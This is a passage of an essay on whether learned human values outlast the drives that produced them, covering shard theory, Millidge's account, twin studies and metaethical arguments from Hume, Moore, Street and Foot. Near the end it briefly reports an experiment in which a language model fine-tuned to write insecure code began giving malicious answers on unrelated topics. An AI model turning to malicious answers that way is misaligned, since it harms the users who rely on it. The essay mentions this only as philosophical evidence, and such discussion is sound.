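*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment on rats that comes closer to testing whether learned values become independent of drives. The experimenters first taught the rats that a visual cue came before sugar water. They then made the sugar water unappealing by giving it together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the cue had become an end in itself, since the rats no longer wanted the sugar water.

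This is good evidence that a learned value doesn't depend on what the original reward is worth now, but the update rule predicts the same result. V for the cue was already high when the experimenters spoiled the food, and the rats had not yet met the cue without a reward often enough to lower it. To support Allport, a value would have to survive years of cues followed by no reward. Slote's discussion suggests a test that would supply this evidence, in which experimenters cut the link between an acquired desire and a person's own welfare and see whether the desire fades. But to test honesty this way, they would have to prevent a person from benefiting in any way from being honest for years, which no ethics committee would allow.

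### What could stop a value from fading

Habit is one possible explanation, because habits can persist without reward, at least for a while. A man who has sold his car may pat his pocket for the keys for weeks afterwards. But a habit needs a familiar situation to trigger it, and values also guide people in unfamiliar ones. Suppose a woman finds an error in her favour on a new tax form, of a kind she has never seen before, and spends an afternoon getting it corrected. Habit doesn't explain why she did this, although it can explain why she always counts out the right change.

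Continuing social approval better explains why a learned value lasts. If people keep rewarding honesty with approval worth 0.3 each time, r never drops to zero. A value that starts at 0.875 then falls to 0.59, 0.44 and 0.37, and settles at 0.3 instead of disappearing. But honesty would still depend on a social drive, so Allport would be wrong and the broad form of the motivation claim would stand. This explanation also implies that honesty should weaken in someone who is sure that nobody will ever find out. That is hard to test, because people can imagine the approval of a dead parent or an absent friend.

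The brain might also reward itself. The songbirds in the previous section show that this is possible in principle, since they have neurons that respond to how well a note matches a song the bird has learned. Suppose that a person who acts honestly gets an internal reward in proportion to how much she already values honesty, so that r = sV, where s is some fixed number. The rule then becomes:

V becomes V × (1 − a(1 − s))

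If s is 0, there is no internal reward, and V halves each time as before. If s is 0.8, V falls only from 0.875 to 0.64 over three occasions, whereas the tin's value fell to 0.11. V still fades eventually if s is less than 1, stays constant if s is 1, and grows without limit if s is greater than 1.

Internal reward and approval together sustain a value more strongly than either does alone. If approval is worth 0.1 each time and s is 0, V settles at 0.1. If s is 0.8, the same approval holds V at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, five times as much. A value could therefore look almost self-sufficient from day to day and still depend on a little approval. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured s for honesty or any other value. Without independent evidence that the brain produces this internal reward, using it to explain values would be as empty as inventing an organ-repairing drive.

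### Shard theory and the limits of the genome

In 2022 Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which tries to explain all human values as products of this sort of learning. It assumes that most brain circuits start out roughly random and that innate rewards are fairly crude. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which triggers an innate reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke, and those thoughts come more readily the next time the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on decisions a shard, and they think a person's values consist of many shards, each active in certain contexts.

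This account explains why people are inconsistent, since a man can learn to be generous at dinner with friends and stingy in the office. It also implies that a learned motive need not aim at reward. The man wants to see his friend, and the reward explains how he came to want it. The shard can even sustain itself for a time, because it leads him to visit the friend, whose smile reinforces it again.

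Attachment to one friend is not yet loyalty as a general standard. Byrnes has complained that Pope and Turner use "values" for what he would call desires, such as liking a brand of chocolate, a particular river or a neighbour. ErisApprentice (2024) compared shard theory with psychological research in *Shard Theory* and found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences. These influences matter especially for values, because a person can decide on reflection that he owes strangers the same generosity he shows his friends.

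Turner supports the theory with an argument about what genes can do, using the fear of death as an example. A child has to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from person to person. Genes are fixed before this learning happens, so they cannot contain instructions to connect those particular neurons to a fear circuit. By contrast, retinal cells are in predictable places, so genes could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. Turner infers that genes cannot directly specify circuits that recognise thoughts about death, cheating, family or another person's status. Values about such things must therefore come from simpler innate circuits combined with learning.

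Turner argues that caring about others doesn't depend on a circuit that checks one fixed location in the brain for the concept of a person. Such a circuit could work if everyone's brain developed in roughly the same way, so that the concept ended up in roughly the same place. But people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so they should lack some of that care if it depended on such a circuit, and they don't.

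A better objection is that genes could link to a concept without specifying its location in the brain. They might encode a few crude examples of trees and have the developing brain connect to whichever neurons respond most strongly to them. Byrnes's Thought Assessors, which learn to predict an innate reaction from whatever cortical activity precedes it, do something similar. Turner himself first put the probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events at under 4 percent, then at 8, then at 3. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 percent after AI researchers found gradient routing, a training method that lets them choose roughly where a neural network stores particular things.

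In his essay *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that the argument would also rule out spines and retinas, which genes build without examining the finished organ. Pope replied that the argument concerns a narrower problem, which is how an innate circuit can connect to a concept the brain has yet to learn. He is right that a retina doesn't have to do this, but his reply also shows how limited the conclusion is. The argument makes a ready-made innate value of honesty unlikely, but it doesn't limit the number of innate drives or how strongly they steer learning. It also doesn't apply to a drive like contact comfort, because an infant can feel cloth without any concept of a mother.

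### Millidge's account

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher with a background in neuroscience, offered a more detailed account in 2023. He called it speculative and probably wrong in many details.

Millidge starts with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that strengthen behaviour which has brought a primary reward. A hungry or cold person gets strong rewards and punishments, so it is fairly clear what he should do next. Once he is fed and sheltered, such strong rewards and punishments become rare. Millidge thinks most people in rich countries live this way most of the time. Their drives leave many of their choices open, but they still have to decide how to spend their time.

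Meanwhile, the cortex has been building a model of the world by predicting what comes next, much as a language model does in pretraining. A girl hears adults praise honesty, sees them punish lying and listens to stories about both. She forms a concept of honesty because it helps her predict what people will say and do. At this stage, she knows that lying is wrong in the same way that she knows which fork goes on the left, and the concept doesn't yet motivate her to be honest.

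The concept then becomes rewarding, partly because people approve when she tells the truth, and partly because honesty often occurs alongside ideas like "good" and "right" that already have pleasant associations. In Millidge's account, the brain's estimates of reward spread from one concept to its neighbours, even when the two have no logical connection. He uses this to explain why certain political opinions tend to occur together. A man who favours one policy and constantly hears it mentioned with another will start to favour the second as well.

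The crucial step for functional autonomy is that the areas that release dopamine receive input from the cortex as well as from innate circuits. Millidge thinks this allows the cortex to override a crude innate alarm, as when somebody recognises that a snake is only a photograph. He proposes that it also allows an abstract concept to generate something that works like a primary reward and trains the rest of the brain. That signal would be the internal reward in the calculation above.

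Finally, the concept guides planning. A person with no urgent need can ask himself what he should do and answer from his model of the world, using what his culture has taught him about such situations. The prefrontal cortex, which handles long-term plans, also learns habits of thought that fit his values. These habits can outlast the beliefs behind them. For example, a man who left a strict church years ago may still feel uneasy about resting on a weekday.

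Millidge concludes that values are mainly social constructions, only loosely connected to innate drives and able to change independently of them, and this makes him optimistic about AI training. His account explains well why values differ so much between cultures and why an argument or a book can change them. It is weakest on internal reward. The cortex sends signals to dopamine areas, but this doesn't establish that any of those signals represents justice, or that they are strong enough to sustain a value.

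### Are the older drives ever out of play?

Byrnes, who counts social drives as part of the brain's innate steering subsystem, objected to the claim that primary rewards become rare. Someone who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress his friends, and Byrnes thinks status is a primary reward in the same sense as food. He suspects the desire for status even explains why people wish they were more consistent. To adapt an example he took from the blogger Scott Alexander, a man may enjoy the thought of studying Swahili, because it would be impressive, but dislike the studying itself, so he sincerely intends to study and never does.

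Millidge agreed that status brings primary reward. He doubted that it explains most behaviour directly, because people gain status by living up to whatever those around them admire, which differs greatly from place to place. This is reasonable, but if status is always worth having, then well-fed people are not short of primary reward after all. The drive for status still supplies that reward, even though culture determines what earns it.

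Byrnes also saw no reason to give words a special role. People can easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, some have values they struggle to put into words, and inner speech matters much more to some people than to others. Millidge answered that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in the cortex, which mostly line up with words. They seem to disagree very little on this point.

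Byrnes granted that although social drives and his particular circumstances led him to think it good to act with integrity, the desire is now part of him. He feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he is certain nobody will catch him, though it is not always enough. This is some evidence that a value can become independent, but it is one man's report about himself, and a borrowed value that had not yet faded would feel much the same. Still, many people would say something similar.

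Byrnes can accept this and still hold that every motivation ultimately comes from innate circuits. In his theory, the thought of acting with integrity triggers an innate reaction that feels good, even when nobody is watching. A person's integrity then no longer depends on any reward they expect from others, but it would not survive the loss of the circuits that produce the good feeling. Allport's claim is plausible if it means that values can become independent of expected rewards from others, but there is hardly any evidence that they become independent of innate circuits.

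Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued that evolution had to make humans seek mates and status as well as food and shelter, so these drives stay active in people whose bodily needs are met. The body also keeps sending reward signals to later-evolved parts of the brain. He argued that these rewards steer what the cortex learns, so its model of the world isn't neutral.

Millidge answered that such drives reward people directly and also influence which ideas about value spread through a society. But he maintained that the same drive can lead to very different behaviour in different surroundings. He also held that the cortex learns mostly by prediction, though he admitted that people's goals affect what they pay attention to and therefore what they learn from.

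Kulveit also had the impression that verbal values sometimes take over a deeper drive, as when a compassionate person comes to believe that the best way to care is to recruit for a movement. He had a related worry about AI systems that learn values from words. Millidge agreed that this happens to people and replied that any commitment to an outside goal has to draw on some motivation the person already has, which brought him close to accepting the motivation claim himself. He and his critics still disagree about how much drives determine, but none of them holds that a person's values can be predicted from drives alone.

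### What hunger does to other interests

If slack allows cultural values to guide people, taking it away should weaken those values. In November 1944, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota began an experiment that bears on this. They wanted to know how to feed the starving populations of wartime Europe. Their subjects were 36 conscientious objectors who had volunteered to go hungry. After three months of normal meals, the men ate roughly half as much for six months and lost about a quarter of their weight.

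Keys and his colleagues published the full results in 1950 as *The Biology of Human Starvation*. The men thought, talked and dreamed about food, and some began collecting cookbooks. They lost interest in sex, withdrew from company and found it hard to care about their studies. Their other interests recovered gradually once they had enough to eat.

This fits the idea that many interests depend on slack, but hunger also made the men weak and depressed. A man who stops going to dances because he can barely climb the stairs may value dancing as much as before. The men's interests later came back, which suggests that hunger had suppressed them without erasing them, much as an animal's learned values can survive a period without reward.

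The men's commitment to the experiment held up much better. A few broke the diet, but most kept to it for the full six months while thinking about food almost constantly. Like Bobby Sands, they went hungry for something they believed in, though they were never in comparable danger. They were unusual people who had already suffered for refusing military service, and they lived in a group that could hold its members to their promise. So we can't tell from the experiment how long an ordinary person would stick to their principles on half rations. But it indicates that a strong bodily drive can crowd out friendship and study without crowding out a moral commitment.

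### Learning values from other people

Direct pairing with reward is a slow and sometimes dangerous way to learn what one's society values. Rigoli and Lennon review two faster routes. In the first, people learn from rewards that others receive. Children who watched other children get a reward after a visual cue later worked for the cue itself, as did children who had received the reward themselves. Folk tales may work the same way, since a child can learn from Little Red Riding Hood that shrewdness is rewarded without facing the danger in the story.

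The second route is imitating other people's goals. In one experiment, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, which at first made no difference to their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to get them. After that, receiving discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon think the children inferred that their peers wanted discs, and began to want them too.

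Wanting a plastic disc is very different from valuing honesty, and the children may have wanted the disc in order to be like the others. Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge this second problem in another example. If a person copies the haircut of someone prestigious, nobody yet knows whether he has come to like the haircut itself or wants the prestige that goes with it. He has acquired a new end only if he likes the haircut itself.

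They combine these mechanisms into a theory of how values change over history. A society's structure determines which actions are rewarded or punished, while imitation preserves older values and makes change more gradual. A medieval French serf whose lord punished defiance would come to value obedience. He would also copy other serfs, but probably not nobles, whom he saw as a different sort of person. The Black Death then killed about a third of Europe's population and gave the surviving peasants more bargaining power. According to some historians, they came to want freedom and autonomy, and revolted to get them. This example fits the theory but doesn't test it, because the peasants might have wanted freedom all along and only then had a chance of getting it.

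Carruthers proposes a mechanism that may be faster still. He argues that humans have an innate tendency to feel what they believe they ought to feel. Wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour. In one experiment, children formed attitudes towards imaginary groups after hearing sentences such as "Squarefaces are good", but pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things had no such effect. The update rule cannot explain this result, because it does not allow a statement alone to change V.

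People's own choices seem to have a similar effect. When people choose between two things they like equally, they come to like the chosen one more. This happens in toddlers, in people with severe amnesia who soon forget having chosen, and in people tricked into thinking they made a choice. The effect can last at least three years. Carruthers suggests that people treat their own choice as evidence that the thing is better, and that this belief then changes how they feel about it, though he notes that this explanation is untested. If so, values could partly sustain themselves. For example, a woman who values honesty would choose to tell the truth, take this as a sign that honesty is good, and value it more.

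The evolutionary argument for such a mechanism is that members of small groups had to actually share the group's values, because pretending takes constant vigilance and others tend to notice it. Carruthers gives approval an important supporting role, since praise and blame strengthen a value that belief has introduced. But most of his evidence concerns tastes, pain and simple likes and dislikes. It makes a fast innate route from belief to feeling plausible, though it does not show that the route is strong enough to maintain a moral commitment that requires sacrifice.

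If Carruthers is right, part of what is innate in human values is a capacity to adopt whatever values the group holds. That would support the origin claim but count strongly against the content claim, as did the example of the pacifist and the volunteer, who both wanted approval.

### What twin studies add

If children learn their values mainly from those who raise them, then growing up in the same home should make them alike. Researchers can check this by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The heritability of a trait is the proportion of its variation in a population that goes with genetic differences:

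heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

A standard way to estimate heritability is to double the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Suppose that the political views of identical twins correlate at 0.6 and those of fraternal twins at 0.4. Heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. Genes therefore account for 0.4 of the identical twins' 0.6 correlation, and the home they share accounts for the other 0.2. The remaining 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 of the variation comes from experiences that only one twin has and from measurement error.

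Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same home typically had a negligible effect. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent and reports that moral and religious attitudes are heritable too. He thinks this refutes shard theory, which he reads as a "blank slate" theory in which everyone has the same few crude rewards and experience determines the rest.

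The figures are less decisive than Miller suggests. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, the heritability estimate will be too high. If people tend to marry partners who share their politics, fraternal twins will be genetically more alike than the method assumes, and the estimate will be too low. Heritability also depends on the population. If a country gave all its children the same schooling, schooling would no longer contribute to the differences between them, so heritability would rise even though nobody's genes had changed.

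Culture can be important even if the shared home has a small effect. Nearly all children in a Finnish village speak Finnish, but a twin study there would not reveal that they had learned it, because there is almost no variation to explain. Similarly, twin studies within one country cannot measure the effect of what all its families teach. Rigoli and Lennon focus mostly on differences between societies and between centuries, and twin studies provide little evidence about these differences.

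Heritability also doesn't show that genes specify a value directly. Turner notes that mathematical ability is heritable, although our ancestors were under no pressure to do algebra. Genes might affect how quickly certain parts of the brain learn. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope said that shard theory predicts no particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He roughly guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in values. Miller's figures therefore neither refute nor support the theory, since it would be compatible with almost any figure.

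Byrnes gave the most useful explanation of how a learned value could be heritable. A girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing might grow up without hearing any. She wouldn't be an authoritarian child, but as an adult she would read more, meet more people and eventually come across the ideas, and they would appeal to her. Genetic differences in drives would therefore lead people towards different values, and the influence of genes would increase with age.

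Miller does report such an increase, but his clearest evidence is for intelligence, whose heritability rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. A study of helpful behaviour found that its heritability rose between the ages of two and seven, but the heritability of personality traits falls slightly with age. If the heritability of values also rises, that would favour Kulveit's view over Millidge's original one, because it would suggest that people's drives still influence which of their culture's values they adopt long after childhood.

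## Whether the origin of a value settles its worth

If people's drives influence which values they adopt, it is tempting to conclude that those values are worth no more than the drives. Suppose Ruth sells an old desk from the shop she co-owns and gives her partner half the money, although he had forgotten the desk existed. Someone tells her that fairness is really about protecting one's own share, and is good only because it does that. Set out in full, the reasoning is:

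1. Ruth's fairness grew out of a drive to protect her own share.
2. Every value is really about whatever it grew out of.
3. So Ruth's fairness is really about protecting her own share.
4. A value is good only insofar as it achieves what it is really about.
5. So Ruth's fairness is good only insofar as it protects her own share.

Step 1 may be true. Step 2 fails for the same reason that the soldier's wish to save his comrades is not a wish for his own benefit, whatever its history. Step 4 is not a biological claim, and it looks false, since a doctor's devotion to a patient doesn't lose its worth when the patient dies. Going straight from step 1 to step 5 requires another premise that connects a value's history to its worth.

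### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what people ought to do without explaining the step. "You ought to resent cheats" does not follow from "natural selection favoured people who resent cheats". It does follow if we add the premise that people ought to do whatever natural selection favoured, but that premise also implies that people ought to cheat whenever cheats leave more descendants.

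Moral naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts, the kind science can investigate. They can accept Hume's point about logic but deny that it reveals two kinds of fact. "There is water in the glass" does not entail "there is H2O in the glass" by logic alone either. One also has to know that water is H2O, which chemists had to discover. A naturalist can hope to discover a similar identity between goodness and some natural property. This is a fair reply, but the gap between natural facts and moral conclusions remains until someone establishes that identity, and the claim that fairness evolved does not establish it.

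In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for whether goodness is the same thing as a natural property such as pleasure. The question "Is a bachelor unmarried?" is closed, because anyone who understands the words knows the answer. But someone can understand every word of "This is pleasant, but is it good?" and still reasonably wonder. The same is true of "Revenge satisfies a drive, but is it good?" Moore inferred that goodness is not identical to pleasure, the satisfaction of drives or any other natural property. He accepted that everything with a certain natural property might in fact be good, but denied that this could be true by definition.

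The example of water also counts against Moore's inference. "This is water, but is it H2O?" was an open question for everyone before modern chemistry, and it still is for a child who knows what water is. Two terms can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), most philosophers therefore think that Moore's original argument has no force against naturalism in general, though most also think it refutes attempts to define moral words in natural terms. Some philosophers still defend such definitions. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumed what he had to prove, because the question will seem closed to anyone who sincerely accepts the definition. *G.E. Moore's Open Question Argument Against the Naturalistic Fallacy* (2022), however, claims that a revised version of the argument decisively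 refutes naturalism.

*Reductionism in Ethics* (Heathwood, 2013) defines reduction in ethics as the view that moral facts are identical to facts of another kind, even if the words for them aren't synonyms. Peter Railton's account of a person's good is a well-known attempt at such a reduction. As Street (2006) summarises it in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the account is roughly that what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he were fully informed. The old man who needs water but does not feel thirsty would want himself to want a drink if he knew the state of his body, so drinking is good for him even though no drive is currently pushing him towards it. Sinclair's *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics* explains that Railton's definition of moral rightness should be judged by how well it explains the way people use the word "right", much as we judge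 a theory in chemistry, and that Railton does not present it as a claim about what the word means.

Railton's account reduces a person's good to informed desires rather than to drives. A hunger striker could know everything about starvation and the origin of his own loyalties and still want to continue, in which case his fast would be part of his good. Learning where a desire came from matters on this account only if it changes what the person wants. A man may stop wanting to feel contempt for foreigners once he learns that it began as childhood fear, but a woman will probably go on loving her children after learning that her love has an evolutionary explanation.

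A more serious problem for naturalists is that moral facts are supposed to give people reasons to act. Railton and others have suggested revising our idea of morality so that moral facts usually give people reasons but don't have to. Critics such as Richard Joyce reply that a fact that might give someone no reason to act isn't a moral fact.

The comparison with water also has a weakness. It relies on a theory of reference from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* describes Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth except that its seas contain a different liquid. The inhabitants use "water" to refer to that liquid, so if one of them says that water isn't H2O, he is not disagreeing with a chemist on Earth. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet where moral words refer to something different from what ours refer to. If people there say that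 people ought to kill one person to save five, and we say that people ought not to, we do seem to disagree with them, at least about what to do.

Timothy Williamson answered in 2025 that both groups could still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. Replying in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) accepts this and asks what it would settle. Suppose a visitor knows everything he "ought" to do in both planets' senses of the word. He still has to decide which sense to follow, and learning which one his own word refers to won't help him. Clarke-Doane concludes that a commitment, not a further fact, ends such deliberation. His argument is close to the one that McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, identifies as the most influential defense of Moore, which presses naturalists on how ethical concepts guide decisions.

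Many philosophers would answer that someone who knows what they ought to do, all things considered, has nothing left to ask. Clarke-Doane's challenge applies to every theory on which moral judgements state facts, including Moore's, so it gives no special reason to reject biological reductions. It does make them less useful than they might seem, because even if "good" referred to some biological property, a person could understand this and still wonder why they should pursue it.

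### The genetic fallacy and the Darwinian dilemma

People who dismiss a value because it evolved are often accused of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. A chemist may get the structure of a molecule from a dream and be right. But a belief's origin can remove our justification for it without showing that it is false. This happens when the process that produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. If a woman reads the time from a clock and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday, she no longer has a reason to trust the reading, though it may still be right.

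Street thinks that evolution creates a problem of this kind for realists about value, who hold that some things are good or worth doing independently of anyone's attitudes. Her argument can be put in seven steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be good or worth doing.
2. According to realists, there are truths about value that do not depend on our attitudes.
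3. Either natural selection has some relation to those truths or it has none.
4. If it has none, most of our value judgements are probably false, because only luck could have made them true.
5. If it has some, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could grasp truths about value.
6. Another hypothesis explains our value judgements better and doesn't mention such truths.
7. So realists have to accept either near-total scepticism or a bad scientific explanation, and they should give up realism instead.

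In support of step 1, Street lists judgements that are common across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, or that a favour is a reason to return one. She points out that people could have believed the opposite. Chimpanzees also seem to feel inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. She thinks natural selection acted directly on such unreflective tendencies, and only indirectly on considered judgements. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and if humans had evolved like lions, our considered judgements about infanticide would probably be different. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative. She also assumes that differences between people's considered judgements are mostly not genetic. This assumption fits poorly with the twin studies of political and moral attitudes, but her argument does not depend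 on it.

Street compares step 4 to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides choose the course. One objection is that people can steer by reflecting on their values and changing them. She replies that reflection always tests some value judgements against others, which won't help if nearly all of them are mistaken. This is persuasive if the errors are as widespread as she supposes, though people also revise their values when they learn ordinary facts, for example that a group they despised is much like their own.

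Street's alternative explanation in step 6 is that value judgements link situations to useful responses, as a reflex links a hot stove to pulling one's hand away. People who judged that they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This hypothesis needs fewer assumptions than the realist's, and it is clearer how it would work. A fire can burn an animal that fails to notice it, but it is hard to see how failing to notice an independent truth about value would harm the animal. Street's hypothesis also explains why people so readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A realist who thinks this tendency is a moral mistake cannot explain it as the perception of a moral truth.

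One reply, from Enoch (2010) in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that natural selection did not track truths about value but argues that it pushed our beliefs towards them anyway. Roughly, survival is at least somewhat good, and selection favoured creatures who thought so and who valued things that helped them survive. Their beliefs therefore tend to match the truth, although neither caused the other. But to use this explanation we must already know that survival is good, which is the sort of belief Street has called into question. Horn argues that any such reply will depend on premises that evolution has already undermined. Enoch could answer that we also cannot check our eyesight without using our eyes. That shows that some circularity is unavoidable, but we can still suspect that we would have believed survival was good whether or not it was.

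In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp tries to explain how moral judgements can guide action while remaining claims about natural facts. He holds that moral truths depend on what a society needs in order to function, including cooperation. *Darwinism and Moral Realism* explains that he accepts Street's evolutionary hypothesis but argues that our moral beliefs still roughly follow the truth. If cooperation helped our ancestors to reproduce, and goodness has to do with cooperation, it is no coincidence that we tend to call cooperative people good. Street's general objection to naturalist views of this kind is that they move the problem back a step, because naturalists rely on their existing value judgements to identify goodness with a natural property. Copp's proposal explains more than Enoch's, but it also has to account for societies that cooperate very well in plundering their neighbours.

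Other critics think the argument would prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response, that the same reasoning would also make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes. Street thinks it probably does, but few people want to say that the evidence for evolution is good only because of their attitudes. Isserow raises an empirical doubt in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, arguing that nobody yet has the evidence to decide between evolutionary histories of morality that would undermine moral knowledge and others that would not. Isserow adds that this uncertainty might be a reason for scepticism.

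Pain is the realist's best example, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street responds by citing patients who report that, after certain drugs or operations, they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation is still pain, it is hard to insist that it gives them a reason to get rid of it. If it isn't, then their attitude to the sensation was part of what made it pain, and bad.

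Street favours constructivism, the view that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things, and does not conclude that nothing matters. On the version she sketches, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their value judgements against one another and against the facts. People can therefore be mistaken about value. For example, a man who looks down on outsiders is mistaken if he would stop after thinking it through. The view also implies that a thoroughly cruel person whose judgements all support one another would not be mistaken, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

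Street's evolutionary argument about values is the best known, but it doesn't support the claim that values are worth having only because they serve needs. If her constructivism is right, Ruth's fairness is worth having as long as it survives Ruth's own scrutiny, whether or not it began with a squabble over food.

### Natural goodness and needs

Biology may have more to do with worth if we ask what living things need now instead of how they evolved. Philippa Foot, developing an idea from Aristotle, held that a thing is good as a member of its kind. "Good" then works somewhat like "large", since a large mouse is still a small animal, and a good tennis player may be a bad father. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective, as is a wolf that hunts alone, because wolves hunt in packs. Such claims describe the kind, not its average member, just as it is true that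 humans have 32 teeth even though most adults have lost some. Foot thought that a person without courage or generosity is defective in much the same way as the oak.

Rosalind Hursthouse's more detailed account, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives humans four natural ends: survival, reproduction, enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of their group. This approach has advantages over deriving worth from evolutionary history. We can often tell that a child is not flourishing without knowing his ancestors' history. It also makes the content of morality less arbitrary, because creatures who depend on one another for decades of care and teaching need to be able to trust one another.

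What is natural for a species can be bad. If killing another male's cubs is part of how male lions live, a lion that does it is not defective. Humans have long fought ideological wars, destroyed their surroundings and cared about only a small circle of family and friends. Followers of Foot reply that the characteristically human way of living is to act on good reasons, and that such conduct is unreasonable. This reply avoids the conclusion that war is good, but it abandons most of the view's biological basis, because they now have to use ethical judgement to decide which human habits belong to a properly human life. A zoologist could observe that people reason and wage war, but could not tell from this which of the two is their natural virtue.

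David Wiggins's defence of needs is more modest and easier to accept. He pointed out that what someone needs does not depend on what he wants or believes. A man can want a cigarette without needing one, and a child with scurvy needs vitamin C even if nobody has heard of vitamins. In the serious sense of the word, a person needs something if he will be harmed without it, whatever realistic alternatives are open to him. Such needs seem to give him a claim on other people that wants do not. If one neighbour needs insulin and another longs for a sports car, most of us think the first has a much stronger claim to our help, even if the second has the stronger desire.

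This is the best case for saying that biology bears on worth, but it still requires a premise about which things matter. A tumour needs a blood supply and an engine needs oil, but we owe nothing to either. We care about the child's need because we already think that harm to a child matters, and deciding what counts as harm requires some view of what makes a life go well. Needs can therefore be very strong reasons without being the only ones, and doctors can respect the hunger striker's refusal while accepting that he needs food.

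### What language models show about facts and values

The blogger apxhard recently tried to close Hume's gap in *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction* by arguing that facts were never separate from values. He observes that someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and which answers are worth recording before any fact is written down. He then defines a value system as whatever "collapses a space of possibilities into a single actuality". By this definition, a speaker who could have said anything and says one particular thing has a value system, so every sentence in a model's training data is a product of values.

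Models trained on those sentences end up polite, friendly and helpful. apxhard thinks this would be surprising if facts and values were fundamentally separate, but makes sense if the models have learned the values behind human speech. He answers the objection that developers train models to be friendly by citing an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers on other subjects too. He takes this as evidence that the model has a single general representation of value, and that the training reversed it.

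This is partly right, because factual writing does carry information about what people value. Someone who lists the safe streams in a hiking guide evidently thinks readers want to avoid illness, even if the guide never states that illness is bad. A model trained on enough guides, recipes and repair manuals could learn a good deal about human concerns, even if its training data included no sermons. Hume's gap gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it concerns whether values follow logically from facts, and that is compatible with people mixing the two in everything they write.

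Information about people's values describes what they value, but doesn't establish whether they are right to value it. "People in this town despise informers" can be true whether or not informers deserve it. An anthropologist can learn to predict exactly which marriages a village will condemn without learning whether any of them is wrong. Similarly, a model's success at predicting moral language shows that the language has regular patterns, not that the judgements people express in it are correct.

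The experiment with insecure code doesn't help his case either. It suggests that a model's tendencies to behave well or badly in different areas are connected, but this is a fact about how models are organised, and Hume never claimed that changing one value must leave the others unchanged. If anything, the result counts against the idea that learning from text settles which values a model will follow, since a small amount of further training can apparently lead a model to use the same knowledge for bad ends.

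The deepest problem with the definition of a value system is that it covers nearly everything. Even a coin that lands heads fits it, because two possibilities have become one. apxhard accepts this consequence and says that the laws of physics are a value system because they select one future from all the possible ones. But then a plague expresses value as much as its cure does. If every event expresses value, we cannot use the definition to judge which events are good, which is what the word "value" was supposed to help with.

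### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Putnam, who invented Twin Earth, also attacked the separation of facts and values, but on much narrower grounds. He pointed to words such as "cruel". When a historian writes that a king was unusually cruel, readers learn something about how he behaved and also something bad about him. Bernard Williams made a similar point about words such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage", which philosophers now call thick terms. Whether such a word applies depends on how the world is, and applying it normally gives people a reason to act. "Good" and "right" are thin terms because they convey very little about what something is like.

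Defenders of a sharp division reply that a thick term combines a description with a separate evaluation. "Cruel" would mean roughly "deliberately causes suffering", plus an expression of disapproval. But this description also fits a surgeon operating without anaesthetic on a battlefield, and it leaves out a father who is cruel through cold indifference. People usually improve the description by asking what would be objectionable about each case, so they rely on the evaluation to find the facts. It may be impossible to say what all cruel acts have in common without seeing why anyone would object to them.

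Williams thought, however, that an outsider can understand the point of a community's thick terms, and use them correctly in describing its life, without sharing the outlook behind them. A modern historian can know which conduct Victorians would have called "unladylike" without thinking any worse of the women concerned. The example also shows why thick terms don't close Hume's gap. If someone insists that a woman who rode a bicycle was unladylike and therefore behaved badly, we can stop using the word that way. We are unlikely to give up "cruel", but our reason is that cruelty is bad, which the definition of the word doesn't establish.

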